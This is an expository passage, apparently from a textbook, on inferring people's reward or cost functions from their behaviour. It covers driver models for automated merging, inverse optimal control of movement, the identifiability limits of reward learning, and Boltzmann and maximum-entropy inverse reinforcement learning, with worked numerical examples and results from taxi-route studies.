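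The arithmetic from the push example also shows how wrong weights can leave the car with less room than it planned for. Suppose a merge shortens a driver's preferred gap by 10 metres, and the driver can restore u metres of it by braking. If the driver's cost is (10 − u)² + ru², the best response is to restore 10/(1 + r) metres. A car that has learned r = 0.25 predicts that the driver will restore 8 metres. A driver who dislikes braking more, with r = 1, restores only 5, which leaves the car 3 metres short of the room it planned for.

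### The driver model in real traffic

In *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) tested a close copy of this driver model on drone recordings of German motorways. The model's reward had four features: keeping to a desired speed, staying near the middle of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other vehicles. They extracted 5,581 single lane changes to the left and tried to learn a separate set of weights from each.

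The fitting procedure failed for 2,302 of the drivers, or 41 per cent. In nearly all of these cases, it seems to have been moving towards a cost function that rewarded drivers for departing from their desired speed. Siebinga and colleagues had taken each vehicle's highest recorded speed as the desired one, which may be a poor guess in real traffic.

They then put the 3,279 successfully fitted models back into the scenes used to fit them. This was an easy test, because the models were given the exact future movements of all the surrounding vehicles. All the real drivers had changed lane, but only 40.2 per cent of the models did. Another 26.7 per cent collided with another vehicle, 15.0 per cent left the road, and 18.1 per cent stayed behind the vehicle in front. The models that changed lane did so later than the real drivers. At the moment of crossing, the average real driver would have hit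 the vehicle ahead in about 5 seconds at the current closing speed, compared with about 2 seconds for the average model.

The reward function learned from safe driving produced many crashes because the procedure gave almost no weight to avoiding other vehicles. It could adjust only this feature's weight, not its shape, which was a fixed function of distance. For example, a driver might pull out into a busy left lane to overtake a lorry. This brings the driver closer to other vehicles, and its benefit comes after the model's planning horizon. No positive weight on avoiding vehicles makes this the best move, so the procedure pushes the weight towards zero, which makes the move a small mistake instead of a large one. Staying in the right lane still scores slightly higher, and the penalty for a collision is now almost zero, so the model stays in the lane and hits the lorry.

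The test was harsh in one respect, because the models planned only five video frames ahead, or a fifth of a second, and hardly any reason for overtaking appears that soon. Siebinga and colleagues took the number of steps from the original work and the frame rate from the recordings, and left longer horizons to later research. Each model also learned from a single lane change, but they doubt that more data would have helped much, because the features would still have been faulty. The results are therefore strong evidence against using this set of features with this horizon, but weaker evidence against learning drivers' rewards in general. Siebinga and colleagues suggest replacing distance with time to collision, which has better support from research on human drivers.

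A poor driver model might still be adequate, since the car replans continually. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, tested the complete controller with 20 people, who drove in pairs in a virtual-reality simulator. Two vehicles met where a slip road joined a main road. The participants believed they were always interacting with each other, but the controller drove the other vehicle in half of the trials.

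The controller merged about as successfully as people did. Collisions occurred in 3 per cent of trials with the controller and 1 per cent of trials between people. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 14 crashes in all, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. However, participants spent significantly longer watching the automated car, and they generally reported feeling safe less often after encountering it. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and some called the automated ones unpredictable, aggressive or reckless.

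Scarì and colleagues had to retune the controller's reward weights for their simulator, which also had no rear-view mirrors. Their experiment shows that a car can complete its merges while making the people around it uneasy, but it cannot show how much of the trouble came from the driver model and how much from the rest of the controller.

Benjamin Recht writes in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that people are bad at specifying their objectives, so what they are optimising must be learned. A driver asked what they want can sincerely say "I want to get home soon without any scares", but the car needs a number for how many seconds of delay are worth a metre of extra gap, which this answer does not give. Recht adds that researchers have to find out how much they lose by modelling people's rewards crudely.

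Dragan extends the argument to the machine's own objective. A person has to write that objective down too, and may leave something out, as King Midas did with his wish. She proposes that a robot should treat its written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted and remain uncertain about the rest. People's objectives also differ, so a cost function that is correct for one driver may be wrong for another.

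### Working back from movement to cost

Movement researchers have a standard way to learn a cost function, which Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions for Inverse Optimal Control*, set out in general form. The researcher first chooses some candidate costs, such as mechanical energy or jerk, and assumes that the person minimises a weighted sum of them:

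total cost = α₁ × (cost 1) + α₂ × (cost 2) + … + αₘ × (cost m)

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The researcher guesses the weights, computes the best movement under them, measures how far it is from the recorded movement, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The researcher repeats these steps until the difference stops shrinking.

For the 10 cm push, the candidates could be the squared miss, (10 − u)², with weight α, and the squared effort, u², with weight 1 − α. The best push is then 10α. Suppose the recorded push is 8 cm. Starting with α = 0.5 gives a predicted push of 5 cm, which is 3 cm too short. Raising α to 0.7 gives 7 cm, and α = 0.8 gives the recorded 8 cm. The ratio of the effort weight to the miss weight is then 0.2/0.8, or r = 0.25 as before.

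In a realistic model of the body, testing each new guess at the cost function requires solving a difficult optimal control problem, so the procedure is slow. Researchers still use it with long lists of candidates because single costs have often failed to settle the question. Many different costs fit the same data on simple reaches because they predict nearly the same path between two fixed points.

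In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (2011), Bastien Berret and colleagues asked people to reach for a bar and let them choose where along it to touch. Costs that predict similar paths to a fixed point can predict different landing places on a bar, so letting people choose makes the costs easier to tell apart. People behaved consistently even with this freedom. The cost that best reproduced their average movements combined the mechanical work done at the joints with the squared acceleration of the joints. People seemed to be both saving energy and moving smoothly.

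A weighted mixture of costs always fits the data used to choose its weights at least as well as any one of those costs, because setting the other weights to zero leaves that cost alone. A better fit is therefore only modest evidence that people combine costs, unless the same weights also predict movements in another task.

### Candidates, noise and changing aims

The answer also depends on which candidates the researcher includes. Suppose a third candidate penalises departures from a habitual push of 6 cm, through a cost of (u − 6)². The best push, in cm, is now 10 times the weight on accuracy plus 6 times the weight on habit. A push of 8 cm is then best with weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on effort, but also with weights of 0.5 on accuracy, 0.5 on habit and none on effort. The researcher therefore can't tell from a recorded push of 8 cm whether the person minds effort.

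Too few candidates cause a different problem. With accuracy and effort alone, the best push always lies between 0 and 10 cm. If somebody pushes 12 cm, the fitting procedure will still return the closest fit, which puts all the weight on accuracy, and a researcher who looks only at the weights will not notice the mismatch. Bečanović and colleagues propose measuring the distance from the recorded movement to the nearest movement that is optimal under some mixture of the candidates. In this example, that distance is 2 cm. If the distance is large, the researcher should redesign the set of candidates.

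Finding the exact distance is usually intractable, because local searches can get stuck at a movement that is not the nearest. Bečanović and colleagues therefore compute upper and lower limits for it when the candidate costs are quadratic and the constraints linear. The lower limit is more useful for rejecting candidates, because it guarantees that no mixture comes closer. Passing the test proves much less, because a push of 8 would pass even if it came from a false belief rather than a dislike of effort.

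None of the four candidate features in the motorway study represented the German rule that drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free. Siebinga and colleagues recognised that no weights on these features could explain lane changes to the right, so they excluded those changes from the test.

Measurement noise adds further error. In the push example, r = (10 − u)/u, so if a camera records 8.5 cm instead of 8, the inferred r falls from 0.25 to about 0.18. A 6 per cent measurement error therefore changes the estimated dislike of effort by almost 30 per cent. Bečanović and colleagues note that recorded hip angles can be wrong by several degrees during walking.

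Whether averaging many recordings reduces this error depends on the method. One popular method avoids solving the forward problem repeatedly. The slope of the total cost is zero at the best movement, so the researcher looks for the weights that bring the slope at the recorded movements closest to zero. This is almost instantaneous even for complicated models of the body, but it is sensitive to noise, and more data does not necessarily bring the result closer to the right answer.

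The push example shows why. Suppose the person always pushes exactly 8 cm, and the camera's errors have a standard deviation of 2 cm. With the weight on accuracy fixed at 1, the slope at a recorded push y is proportional to ry − (10 − y). The r that makes the average squared slope smallest is

r = average of y(10 − y) / average of y²

The average of y² is 8² + 2² = 68, so r = (80 − 68)/68, or about 0.18, however many pushes the camera records. The slower method compares predicted with recorded pushes and gets the correct 0.25. The shortcut also gets 0.25 if the two weights have to add up to 1 instead. In more complicated problems, we can't count on finding a way to set the scale that avoids this error.

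All these calculations also assume that the weights stay the same. Suppose a person pushes 10 cm on half of the trials, when they care only about accuracy, and 6 cm on the others, when they are tired. The average push is 8 cm, which again gives an inferred r of 0.25, but the correct values are 0 and 0.67. In the experiment by Babič and colleagues, the people who were pulled backwards as they stood up may have changed their aims in this way after a failure. Fitting each trial or each part of a movement separately allows the weights to change, but leaves less data for each estimate, so noise becomes a bigger problem.

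A balancing task allowed researchers to check inferred objectives against known ones. Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, asked people to keep an unstable cursor on a screen for six seconds by moving one hand from side to side. The cursor moved according to the rule

cursor velocity = λ × (cursor position + hand position)

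where both positions are distances to the right of the centre. If the cursor is 1 cm to the right and the hand is at the centre, the cursor runs off to the right, and a larger λ makes it run faster. Moving the hand 1 cm to the left stops it. A person can therefore succeed by bringing the cursor back to the centre whenever it strays, or by bringing it to rest wherever it happens to be.

Sadeghi and colleagues simulated both strategies with an optimal feedback controller, penalising the cursor's distance from the centre in one version and its velocity in the other. The two versions succeeded about equally often, so one cannot infer a person's objective from their success rate. But penalising distance made the cursor swing back and forth around the centre, while penalising velocity let it drift slowly. Changing the simulated noise, delay or cost of effort did not produce this difference. The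 researchers then trained a classifier on simulated trials to identify the objective from the typical size of the cursor's displacement and velocity.

To test the classifier, the researchers told six people to keep the cursor at the centre and another six to keep it still anywhere on the screen. The classifier correctly identified the strategy of all 12, although it had not been trained on human data. Six more people were told only to do their best. Some of them mostly controlled position, and others mostly controlled velocity. Two monkeys that had learned the same task also seemed to differ from each other.

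This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because the experimenters knew what the instructed people were trying to do. The experiment also posed an easy version of the problem, with only two possible objectives. Even so, many individual trials fell between the two. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that people may have cared about position and velocity at once, or switched between them. Someone with a third aim would also have been classified as having one of the two objectives or as uncertain.

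### Perceptions that the experimenter cannot see

People act on what they perceive, which may differ from what the experimenter records. Suppose the targets in an experiment have usually been about 6 cm away, and the next one is 10 cm away but hard to see. A sensible person combines the blurred view with past experience. If they weight the two equally, they estimate a distance of 8 cm and push 8 cm, even if they have no dislike of effort. The experimenter, who knows the target is at 10 cm, again infers r = 0.25.

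Moving the target would distinguish these explanations. With the target at 6 cm, the person with the blurred view pushes 6 cm, while the person who minds effort pushes 4.8 cm. In a longer movement they are harder to distinguish, because perceptions, beliefs and commands change from moment to moment and the experimenter sees only the moving hand.

Schultheis and colleagues developed a method for this situation. It scores each guess at the costs by how probable the recorded movement would be if the guess were correct:

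p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the recorded states of the hand. Each term depends on the whole movement so far, because the past contains clues about what the person believes. If a hand drifts to the right and the person does nothing, for instance, they have probably not noticed.

For each guess, the method first computes how an optimal person with those costs would filter their perceptions and choose their commands. It then steps through the recording, keeping a probability distribution over what the person currently believes about the hand. At each step, it uses this distribution to predict where the hand will go next. It multiplies the product by the probability of the recorded position under this prediction, then uses that position to update the distribution. A search program repeats the calculation with different costs until it finds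 those that make the recording most probable.

Signal-dependent noise makes the exact calculation impossible because the distributions are no longer bell-shaped. Schultheis and colleagues approximate each distribution with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. They tested the method on simulated reaches with unknown weights on effort, final speed and final acceleration. Its typical error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027. The error rose to 1.766 when the inference ignored signal-dependent noise, and was still 0.702 when this simpler model used a fixed amount of noise set to the correct average.

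A researcher who models the noise incorrectly can infer badly wrong costs, even when the person behaves optimally. The simulated reaches came from the same model that the method used to interpret them, so 0.027 is a best case. Schultheis and colleagues also assumed that they knew everything except the costs, including the dynamics and the amount of noise, arguing that researchers usually understand these better. The method's only test on real movements used the reaches of a rhesus monkey. Simulations with the inferred costs looked convincingly like the recordings, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs.

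*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to bodies and machines with nonlinear dynamics, such as a jointed arm. The method treats the dynamics as linear close to a reference movement, where the error is small. It can estimate both a person's costs and how noisy their perceptions are, and it allows for some randomness in how they choose actions.

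A person's costs and perceptual uncertainty are hard to separate when the person acts in order to see better. Someone who has to reach a target in a dark room with a lamp on one side might walk towards the lamp first, which takes effort but shows them where they are. A long detour could mean that their eyesight is poor, that they don't mind walking, or that they badly want to avoid missing the target. Straub and colleagues report that their method can separate perceptual uncertainty from cost in a simulated task like this. The researcher still has to specify in advance what form the costs, perceptions and dynamics can take. If the person has a false belief that this form leaves out, the method has to attribute its effects to something else.

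### What perfect behaviour leaves open

Even if the person never made a mistake, and the observer knew the dynamics and the person's beliefs exactly and had unlimited data, the observer still could not narrow the possibilities to a single reward function.

The simplest reason is that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Under that reward, pushing 8 cm is as good as any other action. Because a zero reward is consistent with all possible behaviour, it can't predict what a person will do, so inference methods need a rule that excludes it.

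Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. The cost 2(10 − u)² + 0.5u² is twice the original cost of the push, and its minimum is still at 8. The unknown scale does not affect predictions of one person's behaviour, but it matters when a machine has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, because their behaviour does not show whose wishes are stronger. Movement researchers make the weights add up to 1, which rules out the zero cost and fixes the scale, but this convention provides no information about the person.

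*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever Φ is, the new reward function has the same optimal policies as the old one.

For example, suppose a person can walk from home to a shop through a park or along a main road. Each route takes two steps, and arriving earns a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, both routes are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose the park has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. Entering the park earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and walking on to the shop earns 10 − 5 = 5. The park route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and so is the main road. The penalty for leaving the park, once discounted, cancels the bonus for entering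 it, so the person has no reason to prefer the park. But an observer who inferred the new reward function might conclude that the person likes going there.

The same cancellation happens at every step of every path. If the path goes on forever or ends in a state with zero potential, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no action can change it. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Their result was meant for programmers, who often add small rewards to help a machine learn faster and want to be sure it won't learn the wrong task. The paper also shows that potential shaping is the only kind of added reward that is safe whatever the dynamics and the original rewards are.

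When the dynamics are known, even more reward functions fit. If an action can lead to several next states, the person's choice depends only on the average reward over them:

average reward = sum over s′ of [ P(s′ | s, a) × R(s, a, s′) ]

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. An observer can therefore move reward from one next state to another without changing the optimal policy, as long as the average stays the same. Joar Skalse and colleagues include this redistribution among the ambiguities they analyse in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023).

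Unlike potential shaping, redistribution can lead to wrong predictions when the world changes. Suppose a cyclist always chooses a route with a traffic light that is green half the time over a quiet route worth 3. The observer cannot tell whether the first route is worth 4 whatever the colour of the light, or 8 on green and 0 on red, because both average 4. If the council then changes the light so that it is green only a quarter of the time, the route still averages 4 under the first reward function, so the cyclist should keep taking it, but it averages 2 under the second, so the cyclist should switch to the quiet route. Watching the cyclist after the change would show which function is right, but an observer usually wants the reward function to predict that choice beforehand.

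Perfect choices also don't show how much better the chosen option was. The cyclist would take the same route every day if it were worth 400. A driver who has always slowed down for merging cars may strongly prefer to do so or only very slightly prefer it, and a car that has observed only these merges cannot predict whether the driver will still slow down when it leaves a little less room.

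## How do probabilistic models learn a reward from imperfect demonstrations?

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extracts a reward function from optimal behaviour, and a single mistake can make a method of this kind fail. Suppose a driver can get to work in 10 minutes by one route or 14 by another, and an observer wants to infer w, the driver's non-negative cost per minute. The driver takes the fast route on nine days, but on the tenth misses a turn and ends up on the slow one. If that trip was optimal too, then 14w ≤ 10w, so w must be zero. The observer has to conclude that the driver doesn't care how long the journey takes, even after seeing many more sensible trips.

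Both routes can be optimal only if they are equally good, so the observer would have to suppose that the slow route has a hidden advantage that exactly offsets the four extra minutes.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, offered an early remedy. Their method looks for weights that make each demonstration better than every alternative by a margin, but allows exceptions at a price:

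reward(demonstration) + slack ≥ reward(alternative) + loss(alternative)

The loss measures how much the alternative differs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the places that only the alternative visits. The slack is how far the demonstration falls short of the required margin. The method chooses the weights that minimise half their squared size plus a penalty on the slack. A reward of zero everywhere now incurs a penalty, because every demonstration then falls short by the full loss.

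In the driving example, let the route not taken have a loss of 1, and let the penalty be the average slack. Each fast trip needs a slack of 1 − 4w, or none once w reaches 0.25. The slow trip needs 1 + 4w. Raising w up to 0.25 reduces the slack for nine trips and increases it for one, so the method gives w = 0.25 and the mistake no longer ruins the answer.

However, the method would also return 0.25 if the driver had taken the slow route on four days out of ten. It identifies the better route without estimating how often the driver will take it. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to predict people, because they also have to predict people's mistakes. It mattered little to Ratliff and colleagues, who wanted robots to copy a teacher's way of choosing routes and did not need the teacher to have a reward function. In one test, they drew a path along the roads in a satellite image, and the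 planner then kept to the roads in a new area. When they drew a path that stayed among the trees, the planner kept to the trees.

### Making cheap mistakes more likely than expensive ones

The Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a formula in physics, gives every option some chance of being the one a person picks:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum over all options of exp(β × value)

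The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the person favours better options. Suppose a driver has three routes that take 10, 11 and 14 minutes. If each minute has a reward of −1, the routes are worth −10, −11 and −14.

| Value of route | Probability if β = 0 | if β = 0.1 | if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| −11 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| −14 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

With β = 1, the driver often makes the mistake that adds one minute and hardly ever the one that adds four. As β grows, the probability that the driver takes the best route approaches 1. The "noisily optimal" drivers of Sadigh and colleagues follow this model.

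To infer values from behaviour, the observer can divide one option's probability by another's, which removes the denominator:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × (value of A − value of B))

If a driver takes route A on 73 per cent of trips and route B on 27 per cent, then β times the difference in value is log(73/27), or about 1. This split fits a quite careful driver who thinks A is better by one minute (β = 1) and a careless driver who thinks it is better by ten (β = 0.1) equally well. Adding the same amount to every option's value also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the model does not remove the ambiguity of potential shaping.

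Imperfect choices can provide information that perfect ones don't. The cyclist always took the same route, which didn't show how much better it was than the others. But if a driver's choices among three routes follow the probabilities for β = 1 above, the observer can work out that the third route falls short of the best by four times as much as the second does. This holds for any value of β, as long as it is the same for all three routes.

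The estimate needs a lot of data. Even with 100 trips split 73 to 27, the 95 per cent confidence interval for β times the difference runs from about 0.55 to 1.4. If the driver never takes route B, the best-fitting difference is infinite.

The model also improves on the margin method in the missed-turn example, because its estimate depends on how many of the trips are slow. With β fixed at 1, nine fast trips and one slow one give w = log(9)/4, or about 0.55 per minute, while six fast and four slow give about 0.10. The margin method returned 0.25 in both cases.

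The same formula can also describe people who make no mistakes. Economists, notably John Rust, model people who choose optimally but have reasons that the researcher cannot see, which the economists call *shocks*. For example, a driver may take the 11-minute route because it passes a bakery. If the shocks are independent and follow a suitable distribution, the predicted choices are exactly those of the Boltzmann model. The textbook chapter *An Invitation to Imitation* points out this connection and attributes apparent randomness both to people's suboptimal choices and to the model's simplification of the world. The two interpretations predict the same behaviour, but which one is right affects how a machine should respond. A navigation system should correct a driver who has missed a turn, but not one who is going to the bakery.

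### From average features to probabilities

The formula also follows from a separate argument, which begins with a method that does not try to find the person's reward at all. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes spent driving and the number of left turns. The expected reward of any policy is then

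expected reward = w₁ × (average of feature 1) + w₂ × (average of feature 2) + …

If a machine's behaviour has the same feature averages as the person's, it earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. If the averages are close, so are the expected rewards. This works even if the person is not optimal, but the machine only matches the person's performance, mistakes included. Abbeel and Ng also stress that their algorithm may never recover the true reward function.

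Many kinds of behaviour can have the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it drives in circles.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this ambiguity by choosing the distribution over paths with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread:

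entropy = − sum over paths of [ P(path) × log P(path) ]

The highest-entropy distribution that matches the averages favours some paths over others only as far as the averages require. With β = 1, the driver with three routes takes 10.32 minutes on average. Taking the 10-minute route with probability 0.92 and the 14-minute route with probability 0.08 gives the same average, with an entropy of 0.28, but it rules out the 11-minute route, which the average gives no reason to do. Probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 for the 10-, 11- and 14-minute routes have an entropy of 0.65, the highest possible for this average.

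To derive the general result, attach a multiplier θ to each feature whose average has to match, and another multiplier, μ, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the slope with respect to each path's probability is zero:

−log P(path) − 1 + θ·f(path) + μ = 0

Here f(path) lists the path's total for each feature, and θ·f(path) is the sum of those totals weighted by θ. Solving for the probability gives

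P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann model applied to whole paths, with θ playing the part of β times the reward weights. The argument shows that the model adds as little as possible to what the feature averages reveal, but it is not evidence that people really make mistakes in this way.

The weights that solve this problem are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-probability per demonstration is

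slope = average features in the demonstrations − average features predicted by the model

For the three routes, a search might start at θ = 0, where all routes are equally likely and the predicted average is 11.67 minutes. The slope is 10.32 − 11.67 = −1.35, so the weight on minutes should fall. At θ = −0.5, the predicted average is 10.66 and the slope is −0.34. At θ = −1, the predicted average matches the demonstrated average of 10.32, so the search stops. When actions have certain outcomes, the log-probability has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck at a value of θ that is only locally best.

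A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, much as the Bellman equation does. At each place, they add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue, which gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass then calculates the expected number of visits to each road, which is all they need to compute the slope.

### When the outcome depends on luck

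The method needs more care when a person cannot control what happens. Suppose a driver can take a tunnel, which always takes 12 minutes, or a bridge, which takes 10 minutes half the time and 20 minutes otherwise, for an average of 15. With a weight of −1 per minute, a driver who is fairly good at choosing should usually take the tunnel.

In their 2008 model, Ziebart and colleagues approximated the effect of random outcomes by multiplying each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its outcomes. The tunnel gets a weight of exp(−12), while the bridge gets 0.5 × exp(−10) + 0.5 × exp(−20). The bridge's first term is so large that the model predicts a 79 per cent chance that the driver takes the bridge. It treats a lucky crossing almost as if the driver had chosen it. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. This assumption is reasonable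 on a road map with fixed travel times but fails here.

*Maximum causal entropy*, which Ziebart developed in a 2010 thesis, removes the error. It measures the uncertainty in each action given only what the person could have known at the time. For problems in which the current state contains everything relevant, *Reward Advancement* (2019) writes it as

causal entropy = sum over time steps of the entropy of the action given the current state

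The word "causal", as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains, rules out the use of information from later in the trajectory. A driver at the junction cannot yet know whether the bridge will be clear. The policy with the most causal entropy that still matches the feature averages follows three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average over next states of V(s′)

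V(s) = log of the sum over actions of exp(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These equations resemble the Bellman equation, but a "soft" maximum replaces the choice of the single best action. The average over next states now comes before the exponential, so the bridge is worth −15 and the tunnel −12. The predicted chance of taking the bridge falls to 5 per cent. If every action has only one possible outcome, the equations give the same probabilities as the 2008 model.

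*Control as inference* reaches similar equations by treating planning as a question about probabilities. In this approach, each step of a journey either "goes well" or doesn't, and the probability that it goes well is the exponential of its reward, which is at most zero. The task is then to infer which actions the driver probably took, given that every step went well. This inference favours paths with high total reward, so algorithms for probabilistic inference can also find policies.

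But the same error can arise here. If someone picks the bridge or the tunnel at random and the journey goes well, the chance that they took the bridge is again 79 per cent, because a good journey suggests that the bridge was clear. That is correct for a past trip, but a driver who plans this way overestimates the chance that the bridge will be clear. Holding the probabilities of the outcomes fixed while choosing the policy restores the causal-entropy answer, as Sergey Levine explains in a 2018 tutorial on control as inference.

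### Keeping more than one explanation

Maximum-entropy methods usually return one set of weights, even if the data fit several about equally well. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping a probability for every possible reward function:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × exp(α × sum of Q*(s, a, R) over the observed actions) / Z(R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(R) is the *prior*, or how plausible the reward function was before anyone saw the actions. Q* is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s if they then act optimally, and Z(R) makes the probabilities of the possible actions add up to 1. The number α is the same as β, and Ramachandran and Amir describe it as the observer's confidence in this person's ability to choose well.

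Suppose an observer with β = 1 thinks that a minute is equally likely to cost a driver 1 or 0.1. On the first trip, the driver takes the 14-minute route, which has a probability of 0.01 if a minute costs 1 and 0.26 if it costs 0.1. The observer is now 95 per cent sure that a minute costs 0.1, but this one poor choice has not ruled out the higher cost. If the driver takes the fastest route on the next five trips, the probability that a minute costs 1 rises back to 53 per cent.

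The prior lets the observer use knowledge from outside the demonstrations. For example, if most states probably have no reward, the prior can favour rewards near zero. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of theirs, in which the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy and chooses the most probable reward function under a prior of this kind.

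The probabilities are too complicated to calculate exactly, so their algorithm moves through the space of reward functions in small random steps, spending more time at the more probable ones, and averages those it visits. It recalculates the optimal policy only when a step changes it, which saves much of the computation. In simulations with between 10 and 1,000 states, its estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method. The simulated agents had either stopped learning early or planned only a limited number of steps ahead, so their errors did not come from the Boltzmann formula. This suggests that the algorithm has some tolerance for other kinds of mistake, but Ng and Russell's method was at a disadvantage because it assumes no mistakes at all.

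Whether a machine needs the whole distribution depends on what it will do. If it will perform the task in the person's place, Ramachandran and Amir proved that it should act optimally for the average reward function. A car that has to merge in front of someone may need more than the average. If the driver is equally likely to brake enough to restore 8 metres of the gap or only 5, the average is 6.5 metres, but to be safe the car should plan for 5.

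### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues built their maximum-entropy model to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They used GPS to record more than 100,000 miles of travel by 25 drivers over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the researchers believed this was the largest inverse reinforcement learning problem yet tackled. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

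The models had to predict each trip's route from its start and destination. The features described road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and kinds of turn. One baseline chose the fastest route according to estimated speeds, and another was Ratliff and colleagues' margin method. The third applied the Boltzmann formula to each turn separately, as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does, and the researchers tested both its most probable route and the route with the lowest learned cost.

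| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of distance correct | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann choice at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route under the same model's costs | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

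The maximum-entropy model did significantly better on every measure. It beat the turn-by-turn model by only 1 or 2 percentage points in matching distance, so most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning what drivers care about. The difference in log-probability is more impressive, because it means the maximum-entropy model typically gave the real route nearly three times as high a probability as the turn-by-turn model did.

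These scores measure how well the models predicted routes. The drivers' true costs were unknown, so the learned costs couldn't be checked against them. The model also learned one set of weights for all 25 drivers, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years.

The companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, suggests that some of the apparent error was a response to circumstances. In earlier research it cites, only 35 per cent of 2,517 recorded routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. For the paper, 21 students chose routes on a map under six conditions, such as rush hour and fresh snow, and 15 of them changed their choice with the conditions for one familiar journey. A model that lacks information about such conditions treats a sensible detour around a traffic jam as an error. Adding the time, the day and traffic reports to the model of taxi drivers raised its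 accuracy in predicting turns from 91.0 to 93.2 per cent.

The companion model could also predict a driver's destination. It scored each possible destination by how well the journey so far fitted an efficient trip there and how often taxis went there. After 10 per cent of the trip, its predictions were off by 6.7 km on average, compared with 7.7 km for the best competing method. After 80 per cent, the two were about equally accurate.

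Road maps suit this method because a computer can add up all the possible routes exactly, but a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, which makes an exact sum impossible. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoided the sum by approximating the reward function near each demonstration. Their method requires only that a demonstration be better than small variations on it, so it could suit people like those in the wrist-shaking experiment, who reduced their effort within one strategy and ignored a much easier one. In 2015 Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can learn more complicated rewards. A year later, Chelsea Finn and colleagues estimated the sum over possible movements from a sample of them, and improved the policy that generated the samples as they learned the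 reward. All these methods still assume that people make errors in the way the Boltzmann model describes.

### Counting the same route three times

The Boltzmann model can predict choices poorly when some options are nearly the same. *LESS is More* (Bobu et al., 2020) describes someone who can go around an obstacle on the left or the right, with one equally good path on each side. The model gives each path a probability of 0.5. If the modeller adds two more paths on the right that are almost identical to the first, each of the four paths gets 0.25, so the predicted chance of going left halves even though neither the person nor the obstacle has changed.

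The same problem distorts inferences about what people want. Suppose the person really does go left half the time. The model can match this behaviour only if the left path has a higher reward than each of the other three, with β times the difference equal to log 3, or about 1.1. The observer then infers a preference for the left that the person doesn't have.

Economists know this as the red bus/blue bus problem. Painting half the buses a different colour should not persuade car drivers to take the bus, but the formula predicts that it will. Economists attribute this error to giving each option its own independent shock. If a driver has a hidden reason to like one path on the right, the same reason will usually apply to the path beside it.

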